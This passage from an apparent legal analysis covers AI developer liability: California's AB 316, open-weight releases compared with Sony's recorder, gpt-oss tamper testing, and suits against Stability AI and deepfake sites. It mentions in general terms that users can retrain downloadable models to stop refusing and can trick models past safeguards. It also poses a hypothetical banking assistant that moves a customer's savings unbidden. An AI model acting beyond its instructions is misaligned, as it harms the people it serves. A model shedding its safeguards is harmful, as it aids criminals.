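The California statute AB 316 deals with opacity more directly. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" (Civil Code section 1714.46, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

The ban took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls it narrow but targeted, and says some AI developers had tried the defense.

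AB 316 does not by itself make anybody liable. The plaintiff must still prove negligence or some other claim, and the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If a banking assistant sent a customer's savings to a stranger without being told to, AB 316 would bar its developer from arguing that the assistant had acted on its own. The developer could still make the better argument that the model was too opaque for any reasonable test to have revealed the problem, but a company that had skipped the obvious test would have trouble making it.

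In the fraud case AB 316 would change little, because the developer would blame the ring and not the model.

### Releasing the weights

Some developers post a model's weights online, where anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models come with "no undo button". The developer has no logs of their use and cannot close a user's account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source.

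| | Sony's recorder | Downloadable model | Hosted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker sees afterward | Nothing | Nothing, unless users report back | Accounts, and chats unless the service is unreadable |
| Power to stop one user | None | None | Can close the account |
| Power to fix a fault | In later machines | In later versions, while old copies remain in use | Can change the model for everyone |
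| Power to stop supply | Can stop making recorders | Little, since users can copy the weights | Can switch the service off |

A developer that deliberately releases a model's weights knows that it won't see how people use the model. But like a provider that encrypts chats from launch, it has no particular crime to suspect at that point. Sony was in the same position in this respect, so contributory copyright claims against the developer should usually fail for the same reason, unless the developer encouraged infringement.

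Other points also support the comparison with Sony. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and Ramakrishnan notes that public weights let outside researchers do safety work that they cannot do on a hosted service. Public weights may also reduce the dominance of a few large companies. Running and modifying the largest models takes money and expertise, so their worst uses are mostly limited to well-resourced groups. *Beyond the Binary* reports no widespread catastrophic misuse so far but warns that this is not evidence of safety.

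But a downloadable model, unlike Sony's recorder, has safeguards that users can easily remove. Anyone with modest technical skill can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A developer that knows this cannot count the refusals as much of a precaution against a determined criminal. Victims would argue that the developer was careless to publish a dangerous capability at all, regardless of what it could see later.

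The developer might reply that the criminal who removed the safeguards broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* raises this defense for cases where users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The defense is weak if the crime was the danger that made the release careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that someone who possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Unlike a model that writes persuasive letters, a model that gives real help with biological weapons is closer to anthrax than to a video recorder.

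A developer can test for this before release, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it assessed how well its downloadable gpt-oss models would resist tampering. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below a frontier closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological risks and published the models.

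Victims of an attack would quote that conclusion. OpenAI would point out that downloadable models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well on the test, so an attacker could have used one of those. This is a serious argument about causation, but a court should ask which models were available on the day of the release. Otherwise each developer could excuse itself by pointing to competitors that had followed its example.

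Giving the model away is not a defense either. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, traces the idea of such a defense to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from suits over the harm they caused. The usual license terms don't help much. One license quoted in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) excludes liability to "You", the person who accepts the license, so it doesn't cover the pensioners, who never accepted it.

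Unlike negligence, product liability generally covers only commercial distribution, so it may be harder to use. Ramakrishnan thinks a free release might count as commercial if the company made it to promote its other business, but almost certainly wouldn't if the company had no commercial motive.

The practical obstacle is that victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker ran, whereas a hosted service might have logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty rewards a developer for choosing the riskier kind of release. A negligence rule offsets the reward somewhat, since a jury can treat that choice as careless.

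On these principles, the developer of an ordinary downloadable model, like the provider of the unreadable chatbot, would probably defeat the pensioners' claims because the pensioners lost only money. The developer would face a much greater risk of liability if its own tests had shown that the model could help kill people and someone then used it for that purpose.

### Lawsuits over downloadable models

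The most direct test so far is a class action in federal court in California. Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in March 2026 over sexual images that its models allegedly made from photographs of them. In July they added Stability AI, which makes the downloadable image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the teenagers allege that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability's tools. Their claims include negligence, defective design and public nuisance. No ruling on the claims against Stability appears to have been published by early December.

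Stability generally cannot see what people ask its models to generate, so the plaintiffs focus on what it knew about the models. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports their allegation that Stability released the first version knowing that its training data contained child sexual abuse material. A Stanford study found such material in the data, but the study was published in 2023, after the release, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence of what Stability knew at the time.

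Their better allegation is that Stability, after strengthening its safeguards in version 2.0, weakened them again in later versions to win back users who had complained. If that is true, Stability had built a safer design and gave it up for commercial reasons. This resembles Amy's argument that Apple designed a way to scan photos and then abandoned it, except that Stability had released its safer version. Stability says that safety is a priority and that it has "implemented robust safeguards".

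Causation may decide the claim. If the app used a version released before Stability strengthened its safeguards, weakening them later did not produce these images. If it used a later version, Stability could argue that the app's makers would have removed the safeguards anyway. The plaintiffs could answer that filtering explicit pictures out of the training data, as Stability said it did for version 2.0, is harder to undo than a refusal or a separate filter.

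Stability also faces a copyright suit from artists, *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, which includes a claim that it induced infringement by distributing two versions of Stable Diffusion for free. The trial judge let an inducement claim proceed in August 2024, but that was before *Cox*, and the artists argue partly that the model itself contains copies of their work. Like the claim over NVIDIA's scripts, this one depends on what the company distributed, not on whether it could watch its users.

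Victims can sometimes sue the business that turned a downloadable model into a service. San Francisco's city attorney has sued the operators of websites that make fake nude pictures of real women and girls. The *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that the sites exploit open-source image models and advertise the ability to "see anyone naked". These operators run the models themselves and can refuse requests or shut the sites down. They also resemble Aimster much more than Stability does, because they allegedly tell customers what the service is for.
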